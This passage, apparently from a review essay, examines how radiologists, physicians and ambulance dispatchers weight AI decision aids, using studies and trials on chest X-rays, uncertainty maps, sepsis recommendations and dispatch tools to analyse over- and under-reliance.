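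log(final odds) = 0.88 × log(own odds) + 0.26 × log(likelihood ratio)

Radiologists who used independent evidence correctly would give both terms a weight of 1. The radiologists' first error was therefore to give the AI's evidence much too little weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a finding at 30%, and the AI's result is six times as common among patients who have the finding as among those who don't. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the probability should rise to 72%, but with the estimated weights it rises only to 43%.

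Before they began, the radiologists had read about the AI's performance and seen fifty examples of its output. Only 16% said in a closing survey that they thought the AI was inaccurate, so open distrust probably does not explain much of why they rejected correct advice.

Underweighting good advice would reduce its benefit but could not by itself make radiologists less accurate, because they would still adjust their estimates in the right direction. The second error can make them less accurate. The radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray, so the radiologist's own estimate already includes part of what the AI reports, but the radiologists seem to have treated that part as new information.

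In an invented example, 10% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist notices a shadow and puts the probability at 50%, and the AI gives 30%. Taken alone, the AI's figure is evidence for the finding, because it is well above 10%. A radiologist who treats it as independent of their own estimate and gives it full weight will move from 50% to 79%. But if the AI usually gives about 60% for shadows that look like this to the radiologist, 30% is a reason for doubt, and the radiologist should lower their estimate below 50%.

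With the estimated weight of 0.26, the radiologist in this example raises their estimate to 59%. That is still the wrong direction, but giving the AI too little weight has limited the damage from ignoring the overlap. A campaign to make radiologists trust the AI more could therefore make some of their judgments worse, unless it also taught them to allow for the overlap.

In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists who saw an AI probability between 20% and 60% reported higher probabilities on average than they did without it, although correct updating would have lowered them. The researchers conclude that hospitals should usually leave a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's estimate with their own judgment properly.

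The exact weights are less certain than the lack of improvement, because Agarwal and colleagues did not register this part of the analysis in advance and the weights depend on the form of the equation. The equation implies that people who are nearly certain will change their stated probability only slightly. But in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) found that 377 members of the public, judging whether people in photographs were over 21, changed their estimates most when an AI contradicted a judgment they were almost sure of. Two other models of how people revise beliefs predicted their answers better than the kind Agarwal and colleagues used. These results may not carry over to radiologists who see a probability, because the participants were not clinicians and the AI showed them only which answer was more likely.

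### Whether experience predicts who gains

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, tested whether experience explains why some radiologists benefit from the AI and others do not. They used the answers of 140 radiologists from the same experiment that Agarwal and colleagues first described in a 2023 working paper, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

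Yu and colleagues measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the expert panel's, on a scale from 0 to 100. With the AI's help, individual radiologists ranged from about 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better. If one could sort them perfectly by how much the AI helped them, the top half would improve by 0.47 points and the bottom half would get worse by 0.36.

Sorting the clinicians by experience worked far less well. Yu and colleagues used three characteristics to predict who would gain more: years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools. The half they expected to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and the other half improved by 0.09. None of the three characteristics predicted the overall gain on its own.

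This result is evidence against a large effect of experience on the benefit from AI, but the uncertainty around both averages runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.4 points, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The groups were also divided at only six years of experience, so comparing them gives little information about first-year trainees or consultants with thirty years' experience. Equal gains also do not prove equal reliance, because a senior radiologist who rejects more correct advice and more incorrect advice than a junior may benefit as much.

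Radiologists' skill without the AI did not reliably predict how much they gained from it either. A radiologist who happens to do badly on a set of X-rays will probably do better on the same set the next time, with or without help. If researchers use the first result both to label the radiologist as weak and to calculate the improvement, part of the apparent benefit will be due to chance. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem, known as regression to the mean, by measuring skill on one set of patients and improvement on another. When they deliberately used the same patients for both, they found a strong but false relationship.

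Reports that weaker clinicians gain most from an aid are suspect if the researchers used the same X-rays to identify the weaker clinicians and to measure the gain. Comparisons between juniors and seniors are safer, because a lucky or unlucky set of X-rays doesn't affect a clinician's seniority.

The quality of the advice did matter. Radiologists improved by 0.7 points on average when the AI's probability was within 20 points of the panel's, but got worse by 17 points when it was more than 80 points off, which was rare. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a 2026 analysis by Martin, which found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically.

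Two meta-analyses add limited evidence. In *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, which covers a three-dimensional form of mammography, neither junior nor senior radiologists improved significantly with an AI's help. In *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, junior clinicians using an AI were less accurate than senior ones, after adjusting for the type of scan. Because this compares only final accuracy, the juniors could still have improved more than the seniors.

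### Counting the studies

Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 34 examined the effect of expertise.

| What the studies measured | Findings |
|---|---|
| Performance with the aid | 9 found similar gains for experts and non-experts, 6 found larger gains for non-experts, 2 found larger gains for experts |
| Behaviour | 5 found that experts agreed with the aid less often, 5 found no clear relationship |
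| Attitudes | 4 found that experts trusted the aid less or thought it less helpful, 1 found no relationship |

(The performance results add up to 17 studies, though the review's discussion says 16.)

A count like this is weak evidence because it counts a small study as much as a large one and ignores the size of the effect. It also treats failure to find a difference as evidence that there is none. If non-experts do gain more, but each study is so small that it has only a 40% chance of detecting this, then on average about seven of 17 studies would find the difference and ten would not. The actual tally of nine similar results and six in favour of non-experts is not far from that. If expertise never mattered, the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false difference among 17 studies, but eight studies reported a difference. Either expertise matters in some settings, or researchers are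 more likely to report and publish a comparison when it shows a difference.

The categories also obscure differences between studies. The nine studies with "similar gains" include the one by Yu and colleagues and a chatbot study in which the aid did not improve doctors' performance at all. Two of the six studies in which non-experts gained more are also among the five in which experts agreed less, so the rows of the table are not independent evidence. The review's minimum of 30 participants removed 222 articles and would also exclude the studies of Barrett's oesophagus and atrial fibrillation.

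The count of studies by behaviour is the hardest to interpret because the quality of the advice varied greatly between studies. In the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, one of the five studies in which experts agreed less with the advice, all the advice was right, so every disagreement was an error. In a study with a lot of wrong advice, agreeing less could make experts more accurate.

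A clinician who is more accurate than the aid may sometimes reject correct advice while following a sensible policy. In the earlier example, the aid was right in 80% of cases, the senior physician in 90% and the junior in 60%. If their mistakes are independent and the question has only two possible answers, the aid will be right in about 31% of its disagreements with the senior and about 73% of its disagreements with the junior. If nothing else distinguishes the senior's disagreements with the aid from one another, the senior should keep the original answer in all of them, including those in which the aid is right.

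In the Barrett's study, when experts and the AI gave different answers and one of them was right, the AI was right in 57 of 75 cases (76%). The experts changed to the AI's answer in 21 of the 75 (28%). For non-experts, the AI was right in 78% of such cases, and they changed to its answer in 36%.

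## Experiments that tell users how reliable a prediction is

An endoscopist who disagrees with an aid often has little information for deciding which of them is wrong. Information about the aid's reliability might help. A designer can state the aid's overall accuracy, give a confidence level for each case, show an interval or a set of possible answers, or have the aid give no answer when its confidence is low. Any of these may make users trust the aid more, but it is more useful if they come to trust right predictions more than wrong ones. An experiment can find an increase in overall trust without finding this difference.

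### A display that raised trust

Surgeons who treat tuberculosis of the spine need to know how far the infection extends. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that outlines the infected area on an MRI scan. It processes each scan many times with parts of its network randomly switched off, then colours the places where the results are least certain. On scans from two other hospitals, the program made more errors in cases with higher uncertainty, misclassifying 2.1% of pixels in the least uncertain third of cases and 18.4% in the most uncertain third.

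Nine physicians then reviewed 30 of these cases each. Ten of the outlines were good, ten were middling and ten were poor. Each physician saw half the cases with only the outline and half with the uncertainty map as well, and rated their trust from 1 to 5.

| | Outline alone | Outline and uncertainty map |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Attending physicians | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Associate chief physicians | 3.5 | 3.9 |
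| All nine | 3.2 | 3.8 |

The map clearly raised trust, but we can't tell from these averages whether it improved calibration. In the invented example below, each of three displays raises average trust from 3.2 to 3.8 across 20 acceptable outlines and 10 poor ones.

| | Trust in acceptable outlines | Trust in poor outlines | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Display 1 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
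| Display 2 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Display 3 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

Only the first display makes physicians' trust match the correctness of the outlines. The second raises their trust in all outlines, and the third makes them trust the poor outlines most. Duan and colleagues do not report separate trust scores for good and poor outlines, so any of the three could have happened. A good display could lower average trust if users trusted the aid too much to begin with.

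Two other results are ambiguous. The physicians rated the quality of the outlines higher when they saw the map (3.7 compared with 3.4), although the map does not improve the outlines. They also spent less time on each case, 38.6 seconds instead of 45.2. Perhaps the map helped them find the places that needed checking, or perhaps it reassured them and they checked less. In five cases the program had obviously failed, and the map marked the faulty area in four of them. The physicians only gave ratings, so this result tests the map and doesn't show whether they would have corrected the outlines.

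Without the map, the residents trusted the program least and the associate chiefs trusted it most, which is the opposite of what is commonly claimed. The map reduced the gap between them from 0.7 points to 0.2. But there were only three physicians in each grade, so one unusually wary resident could account for much of the gap, and the increase in trust among the associate chiefs was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Duan and colleagues treat the effect of seniority as a hypothesis for larger studies to test.

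Their design still suits the question, because physicians of every grade reviewed cases both with and without the reliability information. In the experiment by Rainey and colleagues, student and qualified radiographers always saw the model's confidence alongside its diagnosis, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

### One accuracy figure for the whole system

Stating an aid's overall accuracy, the simplest kind of reliability information, made no significant difference to trust in one large experiment. Kellij and Kerstholt, in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, showed 606 people from an online panel a two-minute video of a first responder asking a chatbot about an emergency. One group learned nothing about the chatbot's reliability. A second read beforehand that it was about 75% correct. A third read the same and also saw information in the chatbot's answers coloured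 by certainty, dark blue for about 75% and light blue for about 25%.

Average trust on a seven-point scale was about 4.95 without reliability information, 4.7 with the accuracy figure and 4.8 with the colours. The control questions suggest two reasons for the small differences. Only about half of the people who had read the 75% figure said they had received information about reliability. And those who had received none guessed on average that the chatbot was right 69% of the time, so the true figure was close to what people already expected.

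The accuracy figure probably lowered some participants' high guesses about reliability and raised others' low ones, since guesses varied more among participants who received no information. If trust had changed with these guesses, individuals could have become better calibrated without a change in average trust. But trust varied about as much in all three groups, so there is little sign that this happened.

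The experiment also could not detect the expected benefit of the colours. People who understand them should believe the dark blue statements more than the light blue ones, but participants rated the chatbot as a whole. Similarly, a rating of the whole system in the Swedish dispatch trial would not show whether dispatchers treated the red and orange marks differently.

An overall figure also does not show differences between cases, such as those found for ambulance trips on rare routes, so users cannot use it to decide which predictions to reject.

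### Following a tool that is right 70% of the time

People can also learn a tool's reliability by watching it succeed and fail. In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, Short (2026) asked students to decide whether to close a school, which had to close if at least 6 inches of snow fell. In each of 20 rounds, a student saw a forecast such as "7 inches", made a decision and then learned how much snow had fallen. The forecasts pointed to the right decision 70% of the time for some students and 90% for others, but Short did not tell them these figures.

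In two experiments, one with 208 students and one with 163, participants trusted the 90% tool more than the 70% tool at the end of each set of ten forecasts. Their decisions differed less, as they followed the 90% tool about 90% of the time and the 70% tool about 85% of the time in the first experiment and 82% in the second.

Short concludes that students relied on the 70% tool much more than they would have if calibrated to its reliability. This assumes that users should follow 70% of the advice from a tool that is right 70% of the time, which is a mistake if they have no other information. A student who chooses at random which advice to reject makes fewer correct decisions than the tool does alone, as did clinician B in the earlier example, who followed four-fifths of an aid's advice whether it was right or wrong.

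| Tool's reliability | Share of forecasts followed | Correct decisions if exceptions are random | Correct decisions if always followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 58% | 70% |
| 70% | 85% | 64% | 70% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 90% |

By this standard the students followed both tools too little. Their results with the 90% tool support this, since they made significantly fewer correct decisions than the tool would have made alone. The idea that reliance should "match" reliability is therefore easy to misread. A clinician who hears that an aid is 70% accurate should reject its advice in cases where they have a better reason to believe something else, rather than aim to reject 30% of it.

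### What an interval could add near a threshold

The students had some basis for choosing exceptions, because a small error can make a forecast of 6 inches misleading, while only a large error can do the same to a forecast of 1 inch. Short used 40 different forecasts in the first experiment, and eight of them pointed to the wrong decision. All eight were forecasts of 4 to 7 inches, and the 12 forecasts outside that range all pointed to the right decision.

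In both experiments, students trusted and followed a forecast more when it was further from 6 inches. So their trust matched the forecasts' correctness to some extent, even though the tool gave them only a point estimate. They seem to have assumed a rough margin of error themselves.

A prediction interval would explicitly show how reliable a prediction is. With a margin of 2 inches either way, a forecast of 5 inches covers 3 to 7 and leaves the decision open, while a forecast of 2 inches covers 0 to 4 and stays below the limit. Similarly, if a dispatcher has a patient who needs help within 12 minutes, an interval matters more for an ambulance predicted to take 11 minutes than for one predicted to take 4.

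However, an interval that crosses the limit is a poor reason to do the opposite of what the prediction suggests. Of the 28 forecasts between 4 and 7 inches, 20 still pointed to the right decision, so a student who noticed that these were the risky ones and overruled them all would have been wrong 20 times. Such an interval is a better reason to look for more information, as when a patient's risk is near a treatment threshold.

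Short also tested a display that only resembles reliability information. In half of the rounds, students saw icons for temperature, humidity, air pressure and the storm's path. In the first experiment, the icons always agreed with the forecast, even when it was wrong. In the second, they agreed with the snow that later fell, so a student who read them correctly could have caught the tool's mistakes.

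While students worked through the forecasts, the icons raised their trust by roughly half a point on a six-point scale in both experiments. But in the first experiment, students made fewer correct decisions with the icons. In the second, they followed the forecasts less often, which was right when the icons disagreed, though they were no more accurate overall. Presumably they rejected too many correct forecasts along with the wrong ones, or couldn't read the icons well enough. Around four-fifths of students preferred the version with icons, and more than half thought its forecasts were more accurate, although the two versions were equally accurate.

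People trusted and liked the display even though it did not help them. A hospital that judged such a display only by its staff's opinions would probably have bought it.

### An aid that sometimes declines to answer

An aid can also convey reliability by giving no advice when its confidence is low. Suppose it would be right in 80 of 100 cases, but in only 10 of the 20 where its confidence is lowest. If it gives advice only in the other 80, it will be right in 70 of them, or 87.5%. Users then have reason to give its advice more weight than before, and they can tell that a case without advice is hard.

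In the experiment on financial decisions described earlier, Wolczynski and colleagues tested how people respond when an AI sometimes gives no advice. One group received advice on all eight decisions, while the other received none on two of them. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the table gives the share of cases in which people switched to the recommended option on those two.

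| | Advice on every decision | AI sometimes silent |
|---|---|---|
| Highest self-rated expertise (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of silence differed significantly between the two groups, but the fall among people with lower self-rated expertise was not significant by itself.

The people in the first row rated their own financial skill highly on three questions, but they were not credentialed experts. How accurate people were before they saw advice did not predict how they would respond when they weren't told how reliable it was. The result may apply to a senior physician who is sure of a diagnosis, but it isn't evidence about seniority or skill.

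The self-rated experts seem to have accepted more advice where they needed it when the AI was sometimes silent. Among those whose first answer was poor, acceptance before any silence was similar in the two conditions (60.6% with the sometimes silent AI and 56.7% with the AI that always advised). Afterwards it was 67.2% and 41.4%, respectively. An exploratory analysis also suggests that silence improved the self-rated experts' final answers relative to everyone else's.

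Silence changed their behaviour but did not make them more confident in the AI's recommendations. Wolczynski and colleagues propose reduced mental effort as the mechanism, but in their own analysis it accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of a total increase of about 15.

The experiment can't show whether silence improves calibration, because all the advice was sound and participants never had the chance to reject bad advice. The AI was also silent on randomly chosen decisions, so its silence gave no information about reliability, although participants had read that it would speak when its input was likely to be useful. Choosing these decisions at random separates the effect of silence from the effect of better advice, but a real aid would be useful only if it were silent in the right cases.

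The comparison also slightly favors withholding advice. Where one group got no advice, the other group's AI recommended an alternative even to people who had already chosen a good option, which may well irritate someone who knows the subject. The researchers found no sign that people who met more disagreement accepted less advice later, but withholding advice might help less with an aid that did not contradict its users needlessly.

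### One recommendation or several

When a model predicts a category, the counterpart of an interval is a prediction set, a list of possible answers built to contain the true one in a stated share of cases. The list might contain one diagnosis when the model's confidence is high and four when it is low. Its length indicates how reliable the prediction is, and the clinician has to make the final choice.

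A set of possible answers helps only a user who can choose well from it. Suppose a model's single best answer is right 70% of the time and its set of three contains the right answer 95% of the time. When the set contains the right answer, the user has to pick it at least 74% of the time to do as well as the single answer (0.70 / 0.95). Someone picking at random would be right about 32% of the time overall. Sets may therefore help experts more than novices, but this would need to be tested with both groups of clinicians.

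*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) comes close to such a test with a list of options, though the list was not guaranteed to contain the right answer. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can make blood pressure fall dangerously. Doctors must then decide how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

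The AI finds the 100 past patients most similar to the present one, works out how many died under each treatment and ranks the treatments by that risk. On the records of 6,928 patients, a standard statistical estimate showed its recommendations doing better overall than the treating doctors' decisions. Its advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case, such as those where many of the patient's test results were abnormal. Doctors would probably want help most in these cases.

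The experiment used six complex cases based on real patients. The 228 participants were critical care physicians in the United States. Each reviewed four to six of the cases and chose from 14 to 16 treatment plans per case. Five sepsis specialists had scored every plan beforehand without seeing the AI's advice. A choice counted as optimal if it had the highest score for that case.

Sivaraman and colleagues randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Every physician also decided one case without advice. To find out how good the advice was, they simulated what would have happened if physicians had always followed it.

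| | Optimal choices | Simulated result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| Single recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The only statistically significant difference between the observed results is between the single recommendation and the options to avoid (p = 0.002). The evidence for this difference is weaker in the analysis the researchers had planned, which compared the specialists' full scores instead of the share of optimal choices and only just reached significance (p = 0.049).

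The single recommendation was not significantly better than no advice (p = 0.077) or than the options to consider (p = 0.14), and neither list differed significantly from no advice. So the experiment doesn't establish that the AI helped anybody. The results are consistent with a useful benefit from the single recommendation, or with little or none.

The large gap between 56.3% and 31.8% is easy to overinterpret, because physicians without any advice already made optimal choices 47.1% of the time. They would have done better by ignoring the AI's recommendations than by following them all. The interesting question is why weak advice did not worsen their choices and may even have improved them.

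#### How physicians used weak advice

Physicians often used part of the AI's recommendation. The treatment plans formed a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other. Sivaraman and colleagues called a plan "adjacent" if it matched the recommendation on one treatment and was one step away on the other. For example, a physician might accept the AI's advice about fluids but change the vasopressors.

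| Single recommended treatment | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended plan, all cases | 8.0% | 26.8% |
| Chose an adjacent plan, good advice | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| Chose an adjacent plan, poor advice | 25.5% | 38.8% |

When the advice was poor, plans adjacent to the recommended one were much more likely to be optimal than plans further away, so physicians who compromised with the advice often ended up with a good plan. In the case of a woman with a kidney infection and low blood pressure, the advice raised by 24 percentage points the share of physicians who chose to give a vasopressor only if fluids failed. The AI could not have recommended this plan because it could not express conditional treatments.

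The researchers call this advice adaptation and think that physicians reconsidered the patient when the AI disagreed with them. Some comments support this. Seven participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the case, and five of them had seen a single recommendation.

But physicians could have produced these figures without recognising that the advice was weak. Suppose every physician moved one step from their own plan towards the recommendation. When the advice was good, almost half of the physicians would have started one step away, so they would move onto the recommended plan and the share of adjacent plans would fall. When the advice was poor, most would have started further away, so many would land on an adjacent plan and the share would rise. The table shows both changes. Physicians who moved this way would be combining two imperfect opinions, as in the weighting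 formula.

The experiment cannot show which of these explanations is correct because physicians did not record a plan before they saw the advice, and the "without advice" figures come from other decisions. The researchers also added this analysis after collecting the data, to explain the main result. The rise in adjacent plans under poor advice was not significant on its own (p = 0.09), but the difference between the changes under good and poor advice was significant.

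#### Does a single answer invite over-reliance?

Sivaraman and colleagues found evidence against the idea that, as a general rule, showing physicians several options forces them to think for themselves instead of inviting them to agree with a single answer. They had expected this common argument to hold, citing earlier research in which less prescriptive advice seemed to reduce over-reliance.

The list of options to consider did not prevent over-reliance. When its options were poor, the share of physicians who chose one of them rose from 1.8% unaided to 17.8% with the list. The list of options to avoid also did harm when it was wrong. The share of physicians who chose a good plan fell from 15.5% to 4.1% when the list warned against it. Correct warnings changed little, because few physicians had wanted those plans anyway.

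The single recommendation led to some over-reliance. It made physicians more likely to choose the recommended plan, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the plan was poor. But it did not make decisions worse overall, perhaps because so many other physicians chose a similar plan.

This does not show that single answers are best, because the single recommendation did not significantly outperform the options to consider, and all six cases were complex, with several defensible plans. The treatments also allowed a compromise, unlike a choice between "benign" and "malignant", so the sepsis result may apply better to estimates in minutes than to diagnoses.

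The experiment also does not show what a statement of reliability would have added. The single recommendation came with a note that it was based on the outcomes of 100 similar patients, but physicians were not told how often such recommendations were right. Few physicians seem to have wanted this information. Of the 158 who wrote comments, four wanted to know the AI's accuracy and two its confidence, while 23 wanted a causal explanation for its advice.

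The study also provides little evidence about beginners, because about 78% of the participants rated themselves as experts in treating sepsis and 92% had worked in intensive care for at least five years. Fifteen of them suggested that the AI might be useful to less experienced colleagues. That may be right, but a first-year resident may not know which part of a weak recommendation to change.

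## Trials and usage records from dispatch centres and emergency departments

The MADLAD trial tested whether dispatchers in Uppsala and Västmanland followed an algorithm's advice in their daily work, and whether they followed it more when it was more likely to be right. The dispatchers were sending real ambulances, whereas the physicians in the sepsis experiment treated patients on a screen. Like the physicians, the dispatchers saw a reliability signal, in their case a mark that was red when the model's confidence was high and orange when it was low.

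### Choosing which patient gets the ambulance

From February 2021 to December 2024, dispatchers could use the tool when an ambulance became free and two or more low-priority patients were waiting. They could not use it when something other than medical risk, such as the patients' locations, would determine who got the ambulance. When a dispatcher pressed the button, a computer randomly showed or withheld the mark. Either way, the dispatcher then consulted the nurses.

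Spangler and colleagues' main test of these choices used the National Early Warning Score, a standard measure of how ill someone is, which they calculated mainly from the vital signs that ambulance crews recorded on arrival. A choice was right if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest score, or to one tied for the highest. They did not use the outcomes that the model had learned to predict, such as hospital admission, as the main test because that would have favoured the model.

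| | Right patient first |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 55.7% |
| Dispatchers without the mark (585 situations) | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers with the mark (660 situations) | 68.3% |
| Always following the mark (calculated afterwards) | 72.2% |

Dispatchers did nearly 13 percentage points better than a random choice with the mark, compared with about 7 points better without it. The odds ratio between the two groups was 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, p = 0.047).

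That result was fragile. Some vital signs were missing, and the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates that depend partly on random numbers. They found that changing the random number generator's starting point could make the difference between the groups non-significant. They also stopped at 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500 because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis.

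Even 1,500 situations were probably too few. Spangler and colleagues expected the tool to raise the share of right choices from 65.3% to 70.3%. By a standard calculation, a trial needs about 1,370 situations in each group, or about 2,740 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting that increase. With 1,245 in total, the chance was slightly below 50%.

The two groups also differed suspiciously in size. Before any exclusions, the computer had assigned 969 situations to the group with the mark and 876 to the group without it. Spangler and colleagues suspect that some dispatchers repeated the comparison when no mark appeared. They excluded 350 comparisons in which no ambulance left before the next comparison of the same patients, 200 of them from the group without the mark. The patients in the two groups were similar in age and sex, so the imbalance probably did not distort the result much. If dispatchers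 did repeat comparisons to see the mark, that is also weak evidence of trust, since they would probably not have tried again if they thought the mark worthless.

A secondary analysis used the outcomes the model was trained to predict and showed a similar benefit (63.0% and 69.6%, p = 0.041). This gives some reassurance that the main result does not depend on the choice of score, but the two analyses cover mostly the same decisions, so the second is not an independent test.

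### Departures from red and orange marks

The mark raised dispatchers' agreement with the model from 54.0% to 80.9%. Assuming that it never led anyone to reject the marked patient, it changed the choice in a little under three in five of the situations where dispatchers would otherwise have chosen someone else (46% of the total). The endoscopists in the study of Barrett's oesophagus switched to the AI's answer in only about a third of their disagreements with it, but they had seen the video and had already committed themselves to a diagnosis. An ambulance dispatcher who has not spoken to either caller has less reason to hold to their own choice.

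Even so, the dispatchers relied on the mark too little on average. They sent the ambulance to a patient other than the marked one in about 126 of the 660 situations, and the published percentages imply that they made about 26 fewer right decisions than the model would have. If each departure had been as likely to help as to harm, a net loss of that size would occur about one time in 50. Spangler and colleagues had not planned this analysis, but they published the comparison with full compliance because they thought it important.

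The researchers had planned to compare the two colours. Dispatchers followed 81.7% of the red marks and 80.3% of the orange ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Always following the mark would have been right in 78.5% of the red cases and 67.4% of the orange ones, though this comparison was again post hoc. Dispatchers followed both colours about equally often even though the red marks were more often right, so their reliance had almost no resolution in Lee and See's terms.

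According to another post hoc calculation, the dispatchers would have been right in 71.8% of situations if they had always followed red marks and handled orange ones as they actually did. Always following both colours would have raised this by only 0.4 points, to 72.2%, so nearly all the accuracy they lost by departing from the marks was lost on red ones. The approximate figures in the table are derived from the published percentages.

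| | Red marks | Orange marks |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | about 285 | about 375 |
| Dispatcher chose the marked patient | 81.7% | 80.3% |
| Right if always followed | 78.5% | 67.4% |
| Right as actually decided | about 70% | about 67% |
| Departures from the mark | about 52 | about 74 |
| Net loss of right decisions through departures | about 23 | about 3 |

Dispatchers and nurses who overruled an orange mark did almost as well as the model, so they presumably had useful information of their own. With red marks, they lost nearly one right decision for every two they overruled. The dispatchers could have kept overruling orange marks just as often and gained almost all the available improvement by overruling fewer red ones, so they did not need to trust the tool more in general. The numbers are small, however, and rounding in the published figures could shift them by a few decisions.

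We can only guess why the colour had so little effect. The designers set the boundary between red and orange so that about half of the cases fell on each side, and dispatchers could not know from the colour that the model was right 11 percentage points more often in one half than in the other. In emergency work, red also commonly means that a patient is very ill, so some dispatchers may have read it as describing the patient rather than the model. Dispatchers may also have responded to the colour a little in a way the percentages don't show, because we don't know how often unaided dispatchers would have chosen the marked patient in red and orange cases separately.

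A more serious doubt is whether the trial defined a right decision correctly. Someone in severe pain can have normal vital signs and a low score, and a dispatcher who sends the ambulance there first has made an error only by the trial's definition. The second patient may also have got better or worse by the time the crew arrives. Some of the 26 lost decisions may therefore have been defensible, but the trial did not record the reasons for them.

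When dispatchers saw the mark, they sent the ambulance a median of 96 seconds after pressing the button, compared with 202 seconds when they did not see it. This difference, also a post hoc result, may mean that they spent less time discussing the patients with the nurses, but if so, the shorter discussion did not make their choices worse overall.

Spangler and colleagues found no evidence that dispatchers followed the tool more or less as the trial went on. The odds of following it fell by an estimated 2% a month (p = 0.07), which over 46 months would lower the rate of following it from roughly 87% to 73%. The data are also compatible with no change. Staff presumably came and went, so even a real trend would not show how individual dispatchers changed with practice.

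### An alert for cardiac arrest

Dispatchers in Copenhagen paid far less attention to their aid. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of a program that analysed emergency calls and estimated every second how likely it was that the patient's heart had stopped. For each call in which the probability passed a threshold, a computer determined at random whether the dispatcher saw a conspicuous alert on their main screen. About 70% of the dispatchers were nurses and 30% were paramedics.

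The main analysis covers 654 calls that the program classified as suspected cardiac arrests and that a national register later confirmed, so the advice was right in all of them.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time until the program suspected it | 1.39 minutes | 1.33 minutes |
| Average time until the dispatcher recognised it | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
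| Time from the program's suspicion to recognition | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |

The last row is the most informative. Dispatchers recognised the arrest 20 seconds after a visible alert and 22 seconds after a hidden one, so most of them seem to have ignored the visible alerts.

The difference in recognition was not significant (p = 0.15), but the trial could not rule out a useful benefit. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the published counts, runs from about 2 points worse to 7 points better with alerts. The trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points, but dispatchers who saw no alert already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so alerts could have improved recognition by at most 9.5 points.

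There was so little room for improvement because the program and the dispatchers tended to detect the same arrests. Across all the calls the program processed, it detected 85.0% of arrests and the dispatchers detected 77.5%. But only calls in which the program suspected an arrest could enter the trial, and dispatchers did much better on those than on the rest. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes the dispatchers and the program as missing the same patients, though the program missed fewer. As in the weighting formula, an adviser helps less than its accuracy suggests when its errors overlap with the user's.

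The dispatchers also had good reason to doubt any single alert, since only 17.8% of the program's alerts were right. Dispatchers' own suspicions of an arrest were right 55.8% of the time. A dispatcher who saw an alert but heard nothing alarming in the call was therefore probably right to think that the patient's heart was still beating.

Sending the ambulance might still have been right. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers in both groups had seen and acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests. They would also have sent a full cardiac arrest response to 1,519 more calls that did not need one, or 28 for each extra arrest, increasing the centre's urgent dispatches by 2.7%. Many services would accept the extra dispatches because an untreated cardiac arrest kills so quickly. A dispatcher can therefore correctly believe that an alert is probably false and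 still be wrong to ignore it. Teaching the dispatcher the program's true accuracy would not correct this under-reliance, because it does not come from a lack of trust.

Blomberg and colleagues blame the result on dispatchers not complying with the alerts, and say they should have given more training. Hildt points out that nobody has investigated the reasons. The possible reasons she lists are poor training, distrust, the lack of any explanation with the alert and the number of false alarms. Another may be that the servers were too small for the work and the program processed only three-quarters of the calls. It is hard for staff to make a habit of consulting a program that is often unavailable, particularly when nothing on the screen shows whether it is processing the call.

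The trial measured under-reliance much better than over-reliance because its main analysis excluded false alerts, the only cases in which an alert could have misled someone. Blomberg and colleagues report how dispatchers responded to false alerts only for both groups combined, so readers cannot tell whether seeing a false alert made dispatchers more likely to send a full response.

Spangler and colleagues conclude from both trials that designers need to learn how to build trust in such tools. But differences in how the two aids worked could explain much of the gap in compliance, even if the two groups of dispatchers trusted their aids equally. In Sweden, the dispatcher pressed a button to get the advice, had to choose one of the patients in any case, and lost nothing by choosing the marked one unless the mark was wrong. In Copenhagen, the alert came unrequested in the middle of a conversation,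 when the dispatcher was probably already asking about the patient's breathing. To comply, the dispatcher had to send an ambulance and a doctor at once.

### Vehicle assignment and protocol overrides

Both trials concern a judgment about patients, whereas *Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026) analysed how dispatchers used a system that automatically assigns ambulances to medical emergencies. It found that they used the system less as events became more complex. The study presents this as a paradox, because services buy such systems largely to help with difficult situations.

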